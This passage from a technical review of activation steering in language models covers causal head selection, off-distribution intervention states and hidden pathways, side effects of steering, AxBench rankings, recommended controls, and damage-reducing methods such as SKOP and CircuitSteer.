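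The researchers used the same 50 prompts per task to select heads, build steering vectors and compare the methods. On new datasets, steering succeeded in about 10–30% of cases for criticism and 20–80% for verse, depending on the model. Those tests used only causally selected heads, so they don't show whether the advantage over probes holds on new prompts.

The left/right study doesn't settle the question either. Stöhr and colleagues recommend choosing heads by causal effect rather than probe accuracy, but they compared their chosen heads only with random ones.

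Causal selection need not take much compute. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also estimated the patching effects from gradients, which requires only two forward passes and one backward pass for all heads together. Heads chosen this way had the same overall success rate, 0.40, as those chosen by full patching.

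## Side effects and the controls that reveal them

An intervention can improve its target score even if the researchers have misidentified the circuit or direction. Ablation, amplification and steering can each push the network into an off-distribution state, meaning one it does not reach on ordinary inputs. Such a state may activate a normally inactive part of the network, or damage general ability so badly that many scores change at once. Either effect may improve the target score.

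### How interventions produce unnatural states

Combining parts of two natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a class of inputs always gives two-number activations within a circle of radius 1 around zero. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but patching the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that the only convex region where this can never happen is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

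They also measured the problem in language models, using the earth mover's distance. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one set have to move to match another set. The researchers compared the states an intervention produced with natural states, and used the distance between two sets of natural states as a baseline. All three methods they tested exceeded the baseline:

- adding a difference-in-means vector;
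- replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them;
- distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of activation space and then swaps one variable between two runs.

The gap appeared even where the interventions reliably produced the intended answer. In its model of steering, *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes, rather than measures, a related effect in which later layers decode a state less reliably the further it is from natural states.

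### Harmless and harmful divergence

An unnatural state does no harm if the rest of the network processes it like a natural one. For example, if the next layer multiplies its input *h* by a matrix *W*, adding a vector *v* for which *Wv* = 0 has no effect, because *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. Changing a coordinate from 2 to 5 also has no effect if later layers use only its sign.

The harmful cases involve what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural states but affect the output after an intervention. They illustrate this with a network that has four inputs and three units. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

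unit 1 = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network answers A if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. The difference-in-means vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
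| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering produces the answer A both times. For the first B state, it does so by activating unit 3, which no natural state activates, so we learn nothing from this success about how the network normally recognises A.

Grant and colleagues then move the steered state to the nearest point between the two natural A states. The effect disappears, which they take to confirm that the unnatural state caused it. But this check also removes the effect for the second B state, where steering activated no new unit. Both steered states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the natural A states, where the network doesn't output A. An average of natural states can be unnatural, which is also a risk with mean ablation.

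An intervention may also look harmless on every tested prompt but change the answer on others. In an extended version of the example, the network answers C when a signal from the context is strong enough. The signal has to exceed at least 1.25 on natural states, but 0.75 is enough after steering the first B state. Tests that use only weaker signals would miss this dormant change, and nobody can test every context.

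How much a hidden pathway matters depends on the claim being made. In their conference slides, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding "a" pathway that does something from finding "the" pathway that does it. Unit 3 is a pathway to the answer A, but not the one the network uses. A hidden pathway may be acceptable to someone who only wants to control the output, but a dormant change is still a danger.

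### Training interventions to stay near natural states

The remedy that Grant and colleagues tested adds a penalty when training distributed alignment search. They average natural states that already have the variable values the patched state should have, and call this average *h*_CL. The penalty on a patched state *ĥ* is:

penalty = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, applying this penalty with a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the intervention's accuracy. In an artificial ten-class task, training only on a version of the penalty reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%.

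In another test, the rotation was learned on one group of classes and applied to a different group. The penalty improved accuracy on the new group, and the distance during training explained 73% of the variation in that accuracy. This is the best evidence that the distance matters in practice, but it comes from a small artificial network. As the paper acknowledges, a shorter distance also doesn't guarantee that no hidden pathway is active. The target is also an average, so it could be unnatural in the same way as the average in the example above.

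### Side effects on other behaviours

Even when steering works, it rarely changes only the intended behaviour. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards 47 to 52 behaviours, one at a time, and had a language model score every response for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of a steered behaviour and another scored behaviour showed a significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

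One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse responses, explained about 64% of the variance. Many side effects that seem separate may therefore be versions of the same change.

The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Such reversals occurred in 18–26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways. The cosine similarity between two steering vectors can't predict a reversal because it is the same in either order. It also explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. A low similarity to a safety-related direction is therefore poor evidence that a vector is safe.

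Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how the vector changes as it passes through the network and then applying a probe for each behaviour. Their method used only unsteered text and correctly predicted the direction of 68–78% of the side effects it flagged as large.

### AxBench and the ranking of steering methods

Steering can make a model's output less coherent. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues proposed measuring coherence alongside the success of an intervention in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), and found that plain prompting did better than interventions based on interpretability methods.

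Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, made this comparison on a larger scale, with 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept (*C*), relevance to the instruction (*I*) and fluency (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent response that is full of the concept but ignores the question therefore scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

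Prompting averaged 0.894 across two layers in each of the two models. Three kinds of fine-tuning scored between 0.615 and 0.741. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, scored 0.543. It learns one direction for both detecting and producing the concept. Difference-in-means vectors scored 0.239 and sparse autoencoder features 0.165. Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but scored only 0.098 for steering. For every steering method, responses became less relevant to the instruction as steering strength increased.

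*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 23 methods, including several newer ones, on the same two models. The table compares some of the results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Overall score, Wu and colleagues | Gain in overall score, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | – | 1.18 |
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes activations) | 0.78 | 0.92 |
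| HyperSteer | – | 0.91 |
| LoRA (fine-tunes a few weights) | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Difference in means | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The columns aren't exactly comparable, because the second measures improvement over the unsteered model on 50 concepts and the two teams chose steering strengths differently. But the older methods rank in almost the same order, and A-PSR now beats prompting. A-PSR is the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that steers every layer with a strength that varies by token. It is trained to reproduce the activations of a prompted model, so it depends partly on having a good prompt. It also needs enough data. With 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, it fell behind prompting, by 0.91 to 1.06.

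### Fifteen measures instead of three

The overall score misses most kinds of damage, so Yang and colleagues used 15 measures. One covers how strongly the model expresses the concept, and three cover how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. The other eleven cover side effects:

- relevance to the instruction and fluency;
- knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and strict instruction-following;
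- truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

The researchers combined the eleven measures by expressing each change as a fraction of that measure's range and averaging the fractions. At its best overall setting, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, out of a possible 2. The average damage was 11% of a measure's range in the smaller model and 12% in the larger.

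Any steering method that achieved a higher concept rating than prompting also did more damage. This result depends little on how the measures are weighted. Across a million random weightings, no method beat prompting on both concept rating and damage in at least 99.8% of cases. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, the figure was still 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Steering methods trained by gradient descent generally balanced concept rating and damage better than those calculated directly from activations.

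The test favours prompting because its concepts are things a user can ask for, and its prompts tell the model to include them even when they don't fit the question. The result is weaker evidence about behaviours that a prompt can't reliably produce. Both models also belong to one family and are small by current standards.

### Seven controls

The tests above need large benchmarks, but simpler controls can also catch many misleading results.

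| Control | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Random sets with the same number of components | Changing any set of that size would have the same effect |
| Random directions of the same length | Any push of that size would have the same effect |
| A range of strengths in both signs | The score reflects general damage, or one lucky setting |
| Unrelated prompts, scored by the change in the output distribution | The intervention changes the model's behaviour everywhere |
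| New prompts in another format | The effect depends on the original wording or answer format |
| Free generation as well as token scores | Only the first token or the relative scores changed |
| A plain prompt asking for the behaviour | Just asking would work as well, or the side effects come from the behaviour itself |

Random components should come from the same layers as the chosen ones and write outputs of similar size. Otherwise the chosen set may have a larger effect simply because it disturbs the network more. The comparison also depends on what is measured. In Birardi and Paulo's experiments, random features often suppressed the old answer better than the chosen ones did, but hardly ever produced the new one.

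A random direction is a weak control because models are sensitive to only a small share of directions. A stricter control is a difference-in-means vector computed after shuffling the labels on the examples, which keeps the vector within the range of real activations. When Yang and colleagues used this control, the vector raised the concept rating by less than 0.04 in both models.

Testing both signs makes it possible to split the effect in two. If *m*(β) is the score at strength β, then:

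part that reverses = (m(β) − m(−β)) / 2

part that does not = (m(β) + m(−β)) / 2 − m(0)

If a logit gap starts at −1 and rises to 1 at strength β but also to 0.8 at −β, the part of the change that reverses with the sign is only 0.1 and the part that doesn't is 1.9, so most of the effect looks like general disturbance. Yang and colleagues found the opposite pattern when weak steering improved Gemma-2-2B's answers to knowledge questions. Some of the gains vanished or became losses when they reversed the sign, so those gains weren't a general benefit of small disturbances. Ablation has no opposite sign, but testing a range of doses serves a similar purpose.

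For unrelated prompts, the usual measure is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before the intervention, *p*, and after it, *p*′:

KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / p′(t))

It is zero if nothing changes, and it counts every token, so it can reveal damage that a logit gap would miss.

Testing on prompts in a new format, such as another language, can reveal damage even when the steered behaviour carries over. Yang and colleagues built steering vectors from English text and then tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With difference-in-means vectors in Gemma-2-2B, the concept rating rose by 0.31 in both English and the other languages. But relevance fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the others.

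Prompting for the same behaviour without steering also shows how much of the damage comes from the behaviour itself. Asking Gemma-2-2B to work a concept into its answers lowered their relevance by 0.11 or 0.30, depending on the prompt, because the answers contained unrelated material. It would be unfair to blame steering for that part of the loss.

### A result that fails two controls

The following numbers are invented. An experimenter wants a model to open emails formally, with "Dear" instead of "Hey". For simplicity, a third option covers every other opening.

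| | "Dear" | "Hey" | Anything else | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before steering | 4 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Probability before steering | 24% | 67% | 9% | |
| Logit after steering | 2.5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Probability after steering | 3% | 1% | 96% | |

The logit gap rises by 2.5, so the intervention looks successful. It also passes the comparison with random directions of the same length, which change the gap by only 0.1 on average.

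The steering fails on free generation. Before steering, 12 of 50 emails began with "Dear". Afterwards, two did, and most of the rest began with stray punctuation. Steering widened the gap between the scores of "Dear" and "Hey" by lowering the score of "Hey" more than that of "Dear". It also raised the scores of other tokens.

The intervention also makes the model worse on unrelated prompts. On an arithmetic question, the probability of the right answer falls from 90% to 40%. If we treat all wrong answers as one option, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.6) = 0.55. A typical random direction lowers the probability only to 88%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.002. The steering direction therefore has a much larger effect than a random one, but most of that effect is harmful.

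### Restricting steering to reduce the damage

Several recent methods try to keep the useful part of a steering vector and remove the rest. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) looks for the least disruptive change that moves the state far enough along the chosen direction while keeping the state's length fixed. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) steers along a path that follows the curve of natural states instead of the usual straight line, and measures how much the outputs along that path differ from plausible ones.

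Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, identify one specific source of damage. They study steering that adds a vector *r* to an attention head's query, which helps determine where the head attends. With strength λ and a query of *n* entries, the score of token *j*, whose key is *kⱼ*, changes by:

λ(r·kⱼ)/√n

The softmax cancels any change shared by all tokens, as it does when the residual stream is steered, so only differences between keys matter. In prompts averaging about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention, and steering often shifted attention away from them. In one case, the question stated the price of a pizza, but the steered model wrote that the price was missing.

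Removing every part of *r* that affects attention isn't an option, because it largely eliminates the steering effect too. Luo and colleagues remove only the parts that most affect the balance between the important tokens and the rest, and only in the 20% of heads where this risk is greatest. They call the method SKOP. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where the last column averages accuracy on instruction-following, science, common sense and mathematics:

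| Method | Truthfulness | Corrigibility (1–4) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 1.94 | 60% |
| Difference in means, residual stream | 76.8 | 2.79 | 20% |
| Ordinary query steering | 66.1 | 3.22 | 27% |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 3.19 | 55% |

SKOP kept nearly all the effect of ordinary query steering and reduced the loss of general ability from 55% to 7%. The comparison is somewhat unfavorable to the other methods, because the researchers chose the strength that gave the largest steering effect, regardless of its effect on ability. But SKOP also preserved ability better when they varied the strength. When the task was to find a fact in a 16,000-token text, accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with SKOP. SKOP applies only to query steering, and the researchers leave steering of the residual stream to future work.

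*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) restricts steering to a circuit instead. The method links sparse autoencoder features at different layers if they are active together and write in similar directions, keeps the links most specific to a behaviour, and steers along the linked features at several layers. The links are correlations, so "circuit" is used more loosely here than in most of the field.

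CircuitSteer raised median perplexity, which measures how hard text is to predict, from 27.5 to 30.4 on harmless prompts in Gemma-2-2B. Ordinary steering at a single layer raised it to 41.8 or 46.0. CircuitSteer also lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test by about three percentage points in both Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B. It was the only method with an acceptable setting in all eight combinations of model and dataset. But a method that steers selected attention heads had a larger effect in four of the five combinations where it also had an acceptable setting, and a plain prompt reduced sycophancy more than CircuitSteer did in Llama.

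Saadatinia and colleagues also ran a control that replaced the trained autoencoder with a random projection. In three of four tests, the control produced no acceptable setting, which supports the choice of features. In the fourth, it lowered Gemma's toxicity score by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full method, so most of that reduction didn't depend on the learned features.

The definition of acceptable text is also loose, since it allows perplexity to fall to 1% of its original value. In one test of toxicity in Llama, it fell to 12%. Such predictable text is often repetitive, so the result may overstate how well the method preserves fluency.
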